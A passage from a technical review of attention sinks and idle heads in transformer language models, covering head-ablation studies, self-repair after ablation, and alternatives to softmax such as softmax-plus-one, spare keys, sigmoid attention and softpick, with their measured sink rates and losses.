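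Guo and colleagues' measurement is also limited because it covers one layer and one short text, and a random word after two finished sentences probably gives most heads little reason to be active. In their toy model, the sink's logit is constant only across ordinary characters. When the current character is a trigger, their simplified version gives BOS a logit of zero, far below its logit when the character is ordinary. The toy head therefore switches on partly because the query lowers the threshold set by the sink's logit.

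### Control from the query side

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found neurons that control a head in this way. Each neuron is a single unit of a feed-forward layer and adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream at its position. If a head in a later layer turns that vector into a query that matches the key of BOS, the neuron raises the head's attention to BOS at that position. Gurnee and colleagues call this an attention deactivation neuron.

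In GPT-2 medium, they found that the value vector of BOS, measured after the output matrix, is 19.4 times shorter in the median head than the average for other tokens. To find neurons that might use this, they scored every pair of a neuron and a head by

$$h = w_{\text{out}}^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top}\, k_{\text{BOS}},$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the vector the neuron writes, scaled to length one. A positive score means that the neuron raises the logit of BOS, and a negative score means that it lowers it.

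A high score doesn't prove that a neuron controls a head, because a neuron that raised every token's logit equally would also score high but have no effect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used path ablation, deleting one neuron's contribution to the input of one head at one position and leaving everything else unchanged. They compared the head's attention to BOS and the norm of its output with their values in the original run. They sampled positions at random from the second half of the text because short contexts could distort the result.

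The main example is neuron 3594 in layer 4 and head 0 in layer 5. Deleting the neuron's contribution at positions where it was active made the head attend less to BOS and made its output vector longer. The size of the effect appears only in plots. Five more pairs involve three other heads, and in some of these pairs the neuron's activity switches the head on instead.

This experiment comes closest to showing the switch itself, because it changes one input to the head and measures both the attention and the output. However, it covers only six pairs in a model with 384 heads and about 98,000 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues don't describe what in the text activates neuron 3594 or report whether the model's predictions get worse when the head is on at the wrong time.

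Fesser and colleagues found a similar form of control in a toy task whose inputs use a fixed direction to mark the positions where the head should write nothing. In the trained models with sinks, one singular value of the combined query-key matrix was much larger than the others, as one would expect if the head had learned a single direction that switches it off.

Control from the query can use anything that earlier layers have gathered about the text, such as its language or topic. This could explain why the activity of Llama's layer 16 head 25 differs between code and prose, though no one has tested this. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* offers some indirect support. Models trained with an extra gate on each head lost their sinks when the gate could depend on the current vector in the residual stream, but kept them when it could depend only on the token or its position. Evidently the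 token alone does not provide the information that sinks use to switch heads.

Near-constant sink logits are compatible with this kind of control, because a small change in the sink's logit has a large effect when the head is close to half open. Lowering the sink's logit by 2 opens a head from 12% to 50%. That shift could look small next to the variation in the other logits, particularly in a plot that pools all the heads of a layer. To tell the two mechanisms apart in a given head, one would need to record $s$ and $\ln D$ separately at the positions where the head switches on, which Guo and colleagues did not do in their experiment.

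## How many heads are idle on a given input

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted idle heads across whole models instead of studying hand-picked ones. They zeroed many heads at once and measured how far accuracy fell. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, the final version of their 2025 paper on dormant heads, covers 14 base and instruction-tuned models from three families (Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5).

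Guo and colleagues call a head dormant at a single position, whereas Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call a head idle on an input if it contributes little over the text as a whole.

### Scoring a head

They compared six measurements. Two use only attention weights: the average attention to the first token, and the average entropy of the weights, which is low when each position attends to few tokens. Two use value vectors: the length of the first token's vector and the average length over all tokens. The other two use the head output: its length at the last position and its average length over all positions. Each measurement is used both raw and divided by its average over the heads in the same layer, which gives 12 scores.

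The best one was the average output length relative to the layer. For a layer of $H$ heads and a text of $T$ tokens, let

$$n_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \big\|o_i^{(h)}\big\|, \qquad r_h = \frac{n_h}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} n_{h'}} .$$

Head $h$ counts as idle if $r_h$ is below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, a head is idle if its average output is less than a tenth as long as the layer's average.

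For each question in MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used a score and a threshold to select a set of heads, then set those heads' outputs to zero before the model answered. A head zeroed on one question could therefore stay active on the next. As a baseline, they zeroed heads chosen at random for each input. They tried seven thresholds per score, zeroing up to 30% of a model's heads, and recorded the largest share they could zero while accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

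They measured output lengths before the output matrix $W_O$, which can distort comparisons between heads, but this made little difference here. In three models they also measured after $W_O$, the average share was 8.3%, compared with 8.6% before.

### What the scores found

| Model | Heads chosen by first-token attention | Heads chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
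| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The average of 12.2% overstates how well the alternatives to first-token attention do, because it uses the best of 11 scores in each model, chosen on the same questions used to evaluate it. Relative output length was the best score in eight of the 14 models, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report its result separately for a ninth. Even if it had found no idle heads in the other five, its average would be 8.8%, nearly twice that of first-token attention.

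The four versions of OLMo 2 account for much of the gap. Without them, the best other score averages 10.3% and first-token attention averages 5.9%. First-token attention did best in three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points.

The same experiment gave higher averages on two other multiple-choice tests. They were 21.4% and 10.0% on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and 14.5% and 6.9% on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

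Results for single models are noisy. When heads were chosen by first-token attention, 31.3% of those in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could be removed on PIQA, but none in the base model, although fine-tuning hardly changed how the scores were distributed over heads. Small fluctuations in accuracy around the 1% limit presumably determine which thresholds pass.

The no-op hypothesis predicts heads that write little and that the model can do without, but far fewer heads fit this description than have a sink. Gu and colleagues' sink rate for Llama 3 8B was 99% on 64-token texts, while only 17% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B could be zeroed on the much longer MMLU prompts. Part of the difference comes from text length and the sink rate's threshold of 0.3. The rest suggests that most heads with a sink still do something useful somewhere in the text.

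### Idle heads and sink heads overlap only partly

A head can be idle without attending to the first token, most obviously when its sink is elsewhere, as in OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5-7B. First-token attention was a poor measure of idleness in both models but a good one in Qwen2.5-14B, whose sink is the first token. Of three heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues plot as examples of short output vectors, one attends mainly to the first token, one to two sinks and one to the second token.

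The gap between 12.2% and 4.6% therefore doesn't measure how many idle heads have no sink, because many of them may have one that the first-token score misses. That score also becomes less reliable on longer texts. Classifying 15% of the heads in OLMo 2 7B Instruct as idle required a first-token threshold of 0.265 on PIQA but only 0.077 on MMLU, whose prompts run to about 3,000 tokens. A head with 8% of its weight on the first token would pass the MMLU threshold, though that is hardly a sink. The thresholds for relative output length varied less, staying between 0.435 and 0.473 on the three tests.

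The two scores also locate idle heads in different layers. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, first-token attention placed most idle heads in late layers on MMLU, including over 60% of the heads in layer 23, but on PIQA it marked over half of the heads in layer 3 as idle. Output length gave nearly the same distribution across layers on all three tests.

A head can also be idle without a sink. If all its value vectors are short, it writes little wherever it attends, and it can spread its attention over many tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, the best score for identifying idle heads was the average length of a head's value vectors relative to its layer, which picks out heads of this kind. They fit the broad idea that a head can do nothing, but softmax normalization doesn't explain them, because a head with short value vectors can be idle without attending to a sink.

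Conversely, a head can put most of its attention on the sink and still matter. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the head with the highest average sink weight they list, 0.88, lowered accuracy on one part of their test by 2.6%. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports something similar in models still in training. The study ranked heads by how much ablating each one changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads, especially at early checkpoints, sent attention from every position to the first token.

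This fits what Guo and colleagues saw in OLMo-7B, where attention to the sinks rose long before the sinks' value vectors became much shorter than those of other tokens. Until those vectors shrink, a head that attends mostly to a sink still produces a substantial output.

### Short on average is not zero

With thresholds of 0.435 to 0.473, a head in OLMo 2 7B Instruct could count as idle while writing almost half as much as the average head in its layer. Some of the idle heads may write much less, but the 15% figure counts heads that write relatively little and can't be taken as the share that write nothing.

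The score also depends on the other heads in the layer, so if every head wrote almost nothing, each would have a ratio near one and none would count as idle.

Averaging over positions can also hide that a head is active at some positions and idle at others. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 10 at four positions out of 100 and one of length 0.1 everywhere else. Its average is about 0.5. If the layer's average is 2, the ratio is 0.25 and the head counts as idle, so the experiment also deletes the four large outputs. A head that writes almost nothing at 60% of positions and writes normally at the others may have a ratio close to one, so its no-ops go uncounted. The share of idle heads is therefore a poor guide to how often heads perform a no-op.

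### Always idle, or only sometimes

Under the no-op hypothesis, heads should be idle on some inputs and work on others. In the 2025 version of their paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for heads that hardly ever work. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46 of the 1,024 heads were dormant on 95% of all questions, and in Qwen2.5-7B only 6 of 784 were. So a few heads are nearly useless, at least on such questions, but they are a small share of the heads that can be zeroed on any single question.

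Fu and colleagues describe a more fixed split between active and idle heads. They measure a head's importance by its average gate, $1-a$, over all tokens in a batch. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads have high averages and many have very low ones. They call this head collapse, and in the models they trained it grew early in training and then leveled off. Because this measure averages over tokens, it doesn't show that the same heads are active on every input.

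Fu and colleagues regard the idle heads as wasted capacity, and their models improved when they added a training penalty for uneven use of heads. This is compatible with the no-op hypothesis, because the penalty acts on averages and a head can still do nothing at particular positions. But it suggests that some heads are idle because they never learned a function, rather than because their function doesn't apply to the input.

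The 2025 version reported that dormant heads appeared early in OLMo 2's pretraining checkpoints, and that some heads switched between dormant and active as training went on.

### What a multiple-choice test can miss

In a multiple-choice test, the model reads the question once, and the experimenter compares the probabilities it assigns to the answers. A head that matters for spelling, grammar or keeping a long argument coherent could be removed without changing which answer is most probable. Accuracy can also stay the same when the model gets some questions wrong that it used to get right, and as many right that it used to get wrong.

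The share of heads that can be removed also depends on the 1% tolerance. The 2025 version tested six base models on four multiple-choice tests, using the same relative output length, which it calls HONOR. On average, about 19% of heads could be removed if accuracy was allowed to fall by 1%, but only 8% if it had to match the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 19.6% and zero.

The same version included one test in which models write out their answers, using the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Accuracy stayed within 1% with 26.8% of the heads zeroed in Llama 3.1 8B, 19.9% in Qwen2.5-7B and 16.0% in OLMo 2 7B. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues still caution in the final version that generation is harder to study this way, because one wrongly zeroed head can derail everything the model writes afterwards.

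Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ran a harsher test. They ranked heads by their average attention to BOS on MMLU questions and removed the top ones permanently. Removing any one of these heads alone barely changed accuracy on MMLU. Removing many together gave a more mixed picture:

| Model | Heads removed | Average on eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K, with 12.5% removed |
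|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 86.1% → 31.7% |

Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice average fell by less than a percentage point, but its accuracy on math problems fell by more than half. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6. The removed heads clearly contributed something, even though they attended mostly to BOS.

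Part of the contrast with the earlier GSM8K results may come from whether heads are removed permanently or only when idle. If a head is idle on most inputs and active on a few, zeroing it while it is idle is harmless, but removing it permanently hurts performance on the inputs where it is active. The two experiments do not isolate this explanation, because they have only one model in common, Llama 3.1 8B, and used different methods to select heads. Sok and colleagues' results are also harder to interpret because heads with high BOS attention are mostly in the later layers, where removing any single head tends to matter little.

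### Zeroing, and how later layers compensate

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that replacing a component's output with zero is arbitrary for most parts of a network, because nothing guarantees that zero is neutral. Researchers often use the component's average output over many inputs instead. Zero is the right value for testing the no-op hypothesis, because an idle head's output should already be close to zero.

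If zeroing a head's output lowers accuracy, the head may still have been adding only a constant bias. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zeroing removes this constant along with the part of the output that varies with the text, while replacing the output with its average keeps the constant. Zeroing therefore misses some heads whose output is uninformative but not zero.

Even if accuracy holds when heads are removed, those heads may have been active, since later layers may have made up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described a case where removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single heads on ordinary text, though the repair was partial and varied widely from token to token.

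Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the last normalization step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges what remains, including the evidence for the right token. Zeroing one head in the small model Pythia-160M shrank the stream on all the tokens where that head mattered most.

Backup heads show that removing one head at a time can be a misleading test of idleness. GPT-2 small has three main heads for a well-studied task, naming the person who receives something in a sentence, and eight known backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the backups rank near the bottom of the model's heads in importance when each is removed alone, but near the top once the three main heads are gone. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes that such heads step in at all. It argues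 that on this task the apparent backups already counteract the main heads in the intact model, so removing the main heads only changes the balance between them. If so, two opposing heads could both be removed without harming accuracy, although neither was idle.

Choosing heads by their output reduces this risk, because a head must write a fair amount to oppose another or to need replacing. Zeroing many heads at once also leaves fewer to compensate. Some risk remains when the threshold admits heads that write almost half as much as their neighbors. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues do not measure how the remaining layers change when the selected heads are zeroed.

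## Training models whose attention weights need not sum to one

Removing heads from a trained model can show that they are idle, but not why they developed attention sinks during training. The no-op hypothesis attributes sinks to the requirement that attention weights sum to one, so a model trained without that requirement should not form them. Several groups have tested this prediction by training models from scratch.

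### Adding one to the denominator

Evan Miller's proposal changes softmax very little:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1+\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to using ordinary softmax with a permanent null token whose key and value are both zero, which Wang calls a phantom. The phantom's logit is $q_i \cdot 0/\sqrt{d} = 0$ for every query, so it adds $e^0 = 1$ to the denominator, and its value adds nothing to the output. The weights on the real tokens sum to one minus the phantom's weight.

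The head can now give the tokens little total weight when none of them match. Three tokens with logits of −5 get a total weight of 0.02, while three tokens with logits of +5 get 0.998.

In the gate formula, the sink's logit is fixed at zero and the gate is $D/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the sum of exponentials over the real tokens. By the gap formula, closing the gate to 1% requires a logit of −9.2 on each of 100 tokens, or −12.9 on each of 4,000. Logits usually start near zero, where 100 tokens take 99% of the weight. The head therefore starts almost fully open and has to learn to make every logit strongly negative before it can do nothing.

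### What happens when the sink leaves the window

Deleting a sink with a weight of $a$ multiplies all the other weights by $1/(1-a)$, which is 100 for a sink weight of 0.99. Xiao and colleagues measured how much this hurts in four models reading books. Each model kept a fixed number of tokens in memory, 4,096 for Llama 2 and 2,048 for the others, made up of a few initial tokens and the most recent ones. The table gives the perplexity:

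| Model | No initial tokens | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

Perplexity rises to 1.5 times its normal level in Falcon, the least affected model, and to 350 times in Llama 2, the most affected. A single initial token repairs the first three models, but Llama 2 needs about four. Xiao and colleagues suspect this is because Llama 2's training texts didn't all start with the same token. Its developers added BOS to each paragraph before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with an arbitrary token.

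These results would look the same if something other than normalization had created the sinks. Xiao and colleagues therefore also trained three models of 160 million parameters. One used ordinary softmax, one used softmax-plus-one (which they call a zero sink), and one had a learnable sink token at the start of every training text. They then measured perplexity on one book with a memory of 1,024 tokens:

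| Model | No initial tokens | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learnable sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The number of initial tokens presumably includes the added sink, so the first column shows the last two models without it. Keeping only the learnable token is enough, but keeping only the zero sink leaves perplexity about 10% above that model's best, so the model still relied on some of the real tokens at the start. Xiao and colleagues say that the zero sink relieves the problem to some extent, but with one token kept it did worse than ordinary softmax. The results come from only one book, so the smaller differences mean little.

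The model with the learnable token scored about the same as the ordinary model on seven standard tests. But the token's success doesn't show that heads use it for no-ops, because its value vector is also learnable and could carry information.

### Softmax-plus-one in models up to 1.4 billion parameters

*From Attention to Activation* measured the effect on attention directly. It compares ordinary softmax with softmax-plus-one in models built like GPT-2 and Llama 2, and reports how often the first token is the most attended one, over all pairs of a query and a head:

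| Model | Softmax | Softmax-plus-one | Perplexity, softmax | Perplexity, softmax-plus-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 60M | 48.9% | 2.1% | 31.9 | 31.6 |
| GPT-2 style, 130M | 52.7% | 2.4% | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| GPT-2 style, 350M | 57.9% | 2.1% | 16.4 | 16.3 |
| GPT-2 style, 1.4B | 64.8% | 3.3% | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| Llama 2 style, 130M | 10.5% | 1.6% | 17.4 | 17.2 |

The softmax-plus-one models in the 350M and 1.4B rows also used a different optimizer. The optimizer change can't account for the drop, because in the 130M model it alone lowered the figure only from 52.7% to 42.4%.

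Another experiment in the same paper helps separate the effect of softmax from that of the causal mask. With ordinary softmax but no causal mask among the first ten tokens, the model still formed a sink, on the fifth token. The mask seems to influence where a sink forms but not whether one forms.

Softmax-plus-one removed only some of the activation outliers, which Bondarenko and colleagues had attributed to heads doing nothing. In the 130M GPT-2 model, the average largest activation fell from about 7,000 to 1,100 at the first token, but only from 1,015 to 967 at other tokens. *From Attention to Activation* traces the remaining outliers to the Adam optimizer. Normalization can therefore explain the most extreme outliers, but not the ones that occur at every position.

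### A spare key for every head

Gu and colleagues kept softmax and instead gave each head a spare key vector that belongs to no token. Unlike Miller's phantom, which has the same logit for every query, this key is learnable, so its logit depends on the query. They trained models of about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens and measured the sink rate separately for the spare key and the first token:

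| Addition to each head | Sink rate, addition | Sink rate, first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Key and value from a learned sink token | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned vector added to the output | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

The spare key took over the first token's role even when its value was zero, so a key that contributes nothing to the output could do whatever the first token did as a sink. Giving heads a constant vector to add to their output barely changed the sink rate (last row). If heads attended to the sink in order to add such a constant, this should have removed the sink.

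Gu and colleagues then fixed the spare key's value at different lengths. In one series the value vector pointed along a single coordinate:

| Length of the fixed value | Sink rate, spare key | Sink rate, first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

As the researchers lengthened the spare key's value vector, the sink moved back to the first token, whose value vector training can shrink. The same happened when they spread the length evenly over all coordinates, and the loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.73 throughout. This is the most direct evidence that a sink's value has to be near zero, because the researchers set the value themselves.

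When all heads in a layer shared one spare key with a learned value, 12.4% of heads went back to using the first token as a sink, compared with only 0.2% when the shared key's value was zero. This makes sense if heads use the spare key for no-ops, since a value of zero works as a no-op for every head, unlike a shared nonzero vector.

Without the spare key, only 18% of heads had a sink on the first token, but 73% used the key when it was available. The first token may have been a poor sink because it varied across training texts. When Gu and colleagues put the same token at the start of every text, its sink rate rose to 74%. A model can therefore have a low sink rate because it lacks a good place for a sink, even if its heads would use one.

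### Sigmoid attention, with and without the division

Adding a spare key keeps normalization in place, since the weights still sum to one when the key is included. Gu and colleagues removed normalization by replacing the exponential with a sigmoid, $A_{ij} = \sigma(s_{ij})$, and not dividing by the sum, so each weight lies between zero and one regardless of the others. For comparison, they trained the same model with the division restored. They also tried two other unnormalized versions, one using the raw scores as weights and the other using ELU plus one, a smooth function that is always positive and grows linearly for large scores.

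| Attention weights | Divided by their sum | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |
| Raw scores | No | 0.0% | 3.99 |

Weights that don't sum to one aren't directly comparable with the threshold of 0.3, so Gu and colleagues divided them by their sum when computing the sink rate, but not in the model. This makes the low rates more convincing, because a head whose weights were all tiny, but largest on the first token, would still have counted as having a sink.

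They repeated the main comparison with models of about 1 billion parameters and measured a sink rate of 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with unnormalized sigmoid attention. Guo and colleagues also found that replacing softmax with ReLU removed the sink in their toy task, and Ran-Milo proved that a ReLU head can solve one such task without a sink.

### Softpick and other rectified functions

Sigmoid weights and softmax-plus-one weights can get very close to zero but never reach it. Softpick, the function introduced in *Softpick*, can output exact zeros:

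$$A_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{s_{ij}}-1\big)}{\sum_{l}\big|e^{s_{il}}-1\big|}.$$

A token with a negative logit gets a weight of exactly zero, because ReLU turns the negative value $e^{s}-1$ into zero. The token still adds $1-e^{s}$ to the denominator. If $P$ is the sum of $e^{s}-1$ over the tokens with positive logits and $N$ is the sum of $1-e^{s}$ over those with negative logits, the weights sum to $P/(P+N)$, which can be anything from zero to one.

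An earlier design also used ReLU in the denominator. Its weights are all zero if every logit is negative and sum to one otherwise. When the weights are all zero, the head gets no gradient, so it may never become active again. Softpick's denominator avoids this because tokens with negative logits still affect the other weights, and their logits still get a gradient.

To compare these functions, *Softpick* reports short runs of a 340-million-parameter model, each 10,000 steps long:

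| Attention function | Sink rate |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% |
| Softmax after removing tokens with negative logits | 25.6% |
| Softmax-plus-one | 16.4% |
| Phantom with a learned logit, as in GPT-OSS | 8.8% |
| ReLU-softmax | 4.6% |
| Softpick | 0.0% |

The row below softmax fits the normalization account well. Removing tokens with negative logits makes attention sparse, but the remaining weights still sum to one, and most of the sinks remain. ReLU-softmax is presumably the earlier design whose weights can sum to zero but not to a value between zero and one.

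In full training runs, softpick also had a sink rate of zero, compared with 63.4% for softmax at 340 million parameters and 15.0% at 1.8 billion. In the 340M softpick model, more than 99% of the attention weights were exactly zero. One head in the softmax model attended almost entirely to the first token. The head in the same position in the softpick model gave every token zero weight on one text and attended to particular tokens on two others. The models were trained separately, so the two heads may not have the same function, but the softpick head was a literal no-op on the text where all its weights were zero.

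### Why softmax-plus-one leaves some sinks

Softmax-plus-one gives a head a new way to do nothing without closing off the old one. Let $D'$ be the sum of exponentials over all real tokens except the first, and suppose that the first token's value vector is near zero. The gate is then

$$\frac{D'}{D' + 1 + e^{s_{i1}}}.$$

Training can make the head do nothing by lowering $D'$, which shifts the weight to the phantom, or by raising the first token's logit $s_{i1}$. The output is the same either way. Raising $s_{i1}$ only requires one key to match the query, while lowering $D'$ requires every other token to score far below zero. The phantom's logit is fixed at zero, so the first token's logit can easily exceed it.

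If that is right, a phantom with an adjustable logit should attract more of the weight. The short runs are consistent with this, as learning a phantom logit for each head lowered the sink rate from 16.4% to 8.8%. Wang found that the learned logits in the finished GPT-OSS-20B average between 1.1 and 4.1 depending on the layer, so training evidently produced a stronger phantom than Miller's. With a phantom logit of 4.1, a head can be 99% closed over 4,000 tokens if their logits are −8.8, whereas Miller's phantom requires −12.9. Gu and colleagues' spare key, whose logit can also vary with the query, removed the first-token sink completely, though in a smaller model with a different training setup.

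Some of the remaining attention to the first token may not be for no-ops. GPT-OSS-20B alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. In six of the 12 whole-text layers, the first position still gets 9% to 17% of the attention, and its value vector is 1.1 to 2.9 times the typical length. A phantom with a value of zero can't replace a token that contributes this much.

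The size of the leftover sink is uncertain. A sink rate of 16.4% means the first token gets at least 5% of all attention, which is close to the 4% that *From Attention to Activation* reports for its 130M model. But in that model the first token was the most attended in only about 2% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with strong sinks in a sixth of the heads. The runs differed in length, architecture and data, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

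### Quality as models grow

If normalization interferes with useful computation, removing it should improve predictions. Wang tested this by training pairs of models at four sizes. The two models in each pair had the same starting weights and order of training data, and differed only in whether their heads had a phantom with a learned logit. The phantom lowered the loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters, 0.0068 at 50 million and 0.0052 at 124 million. Baseline losses at these sizes ranged from 4.21 to 3.37. At 350 million parameters the loss fell by 0.0103 on average, but most of that came from one of the three runs, which improved by 0.0271 while the other two improved by 0.0013 and 0.0026.

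These gains are small, although the phantom received 12% of all attention in the smallest models and 54% in the largest. Wang suggests that larger ordinary models get better at imitating a phantom with a first-token sink, so adding one helps them less. The sum-to-one constraint therefore does affect performance, but models learn to work around it with little harm.

Functions that replace softmax have had more trouble in larger models. Sigmoid attention without normalization had a slightly lower loss than softmax at 60 million parameters (3.70 against 3.73) and a slightly higher one at 1 billion (3.10 against 3.07). Softpick's training loss was within 0.004 of softmax's at 340 million parameters, but 0.12 worse at 1.8 billion. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the larger softpick model scored 43.5% and the softmax model 49.4%. All of these runs used settings that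 suit softmax, so better tuning might close part of the gap.

*Softpick* offers two hypotheses about the loss of quality, one of which concerns the denominator. Suppose a matching token has a logit of 7 and all the others have −5. Softpick gives the match a weight of 0.92 with 100 other tokens but only 0.22 with 4,000, whereas softmax would give 0.999 and 0.98. Each irrelevant token acts as a small null token, so a head's output shrinks in a long text even when the head has found a match.

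The other hypothesis is that too many heads stop working. *Softpick* counts a head as dead if it outputs practically nothing on at least 95% of tokens. By the end of training, 9.1% of heads in the 340M model and 20.9% in the 1.8B model were dead by this definition. Removing them had very different effects:

| Model | LAMBADA accuracy, all heads | Without dead heads |
|---|---|---|
| 340M | 37.0% | 19.0% |
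| 1.8B | 44.5% | 44.5% |

In the smaller model, the heads labeled "dead" write nothing at nearly every position, but the model depends on them at the rest, so they are not dead. The no-op hypothesis predicts this behavior for specialized heads. In the larger model, the "dead" heads contribute almost nothing, and their capacity seems wasted.

Phantoms have scaled better so far. The 1.4B model with softmax-plus-one matched its softmax counterpart, and OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with learned phantoms. Phantoms therefore work at 20 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether they help, because OpenAI has not released a comparable GPT-OSS model without them.

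### Which comparisons isolate the constraint

A lower sink rate after a change to softmax isn't enough to blame normalization, because sink rates also respond to how training is set up. Gu and colleagues show how much with an elegant control. They kept softmax but multiplied all the weights by a constant $\alpha$, so that they summed to $\alpha$ instead of one:

| Weights sum to | Sink rate | Validation loss |
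|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.1% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.2 | 9.4% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 3.76 |
| 0.05 | 4.5% | 3.78 |

Multiplying the weights by $\alpha$ is the same as multiplying the value matrix by $\alpha$, and the model can undo that by learning larger values, so the change doesn't affect what a head can express. Gu and colleagues prove that training with it is equivalent to training with ordinary softmax but different initialization, learning rate and other optimizer settings for the value matrix. The sink rate nevertheless fell by a factor of five, with the weights still required to sum to a fixed number.

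The learning rate alone matters about as much. With ordinary softmax and 20,000 steps, the sink rate was 2.9% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 32.2% at 0.0008. Sigmoid attention without normalization stayed between 0.2% and 0.8% across three learning rates and four strengths of weight decay, so its lack of sinks is unlikely to depend on one setting. At the lowest learning rate, the contrast is much weaker because softmax also had few sinks.

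Comparing sigmoid attention with and without dividing the weights by their sum is cleaner than comparing sigmoid with softmax, because the function that scores each token stays the same. But the division both makes the weights depend on one another and sets the scale of the output. Without it, 2,000 tokens with a weight of 0.5 each have a total weight of 1,000, so the undivided model starts training with much larger outputs and different gradients.

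Another set of runs helps to identify which property of the division matters. Gu and colleagues replaced the sum in the denominator with

$$Z_i = \Big(\sum_l w_{il}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $w_{il}$ is a token's score before the division. The weights no longer sum to one unless $p=1$. With sigmoid scores and $p$ above one, the first token still developed the extremely large activations that usually accompany a sink. (They used these as the measure because the sink rate assumes weights that sum to one.) For $p>1$ the weights always sum to at least one, so a head still cannot make them all small.

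Softmax scores with $p$ below one behave differently. For $p = 1/2$, a head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/n^2$, so the total is only $1/n$. On a long text, such a head can come close to doing nothing without a sink, and the large activations were indeed milder in these runs, though they did not disappear. The important property is therefore whether all the weights can be small together, and requiring them to sum to one is the most familiar way to prevent that. Ran-Milo's theorem depends on the same property.

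Wang ran a control to test whether the benefit came from dropping the sum-to-one constraint. A learned factor for each token, computed from the length of its value vector, could reduce that token's contribution. In one version the head then rescaled its attention weights to sum to one, and in the other it did not. With rescaling, the factors stayed at 0.987 or higher on average and the loss did not reliably improve. Without rescaling, the head could write less in total, and the loss fell by 0.004 to 0.007.

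The phantom comparison changes the least, because it adds one term to the denominator and leaves the scores, the competition between tokens and the size of the weights almost unchanged. In Wang's 350M models, giving the heads this other way to do nothing removed both signs that the first token was a null token. The first token's share of attention fell from 11% to 0.7%, and the length of its value vector rose from 36% to 101% of the length of later tokens' value vectors.

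## Keeping softmax and adding a gate that can close the head

If heads form sinks because softmax gives them no other way to output nothing, a model that keeps softmax but adds a separate way to turn off each head should not need sinks. Bondarenko and colleagues built two such mechanisms in 2023 to remove the outliers that kept them from storing activations as 8-bit numbers.

### How resting heads lead to enormous activations

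The proposed explanation for these outliers is that a head does nothing by putting its attention weight on a null token, which requires a large gap between the logits.

The third step explains how the preceding feed-forward layer produces this gap. Layer normalization rescales each vector to about the same length before the head computes queries and keys, so the feed-forward layer can make a token stand out only by making a few entries of its vector so large that they dominate after the rescaling. Finally, because softmax weights never reach zero, the gap and these large entries keep growing for as long as training continues.

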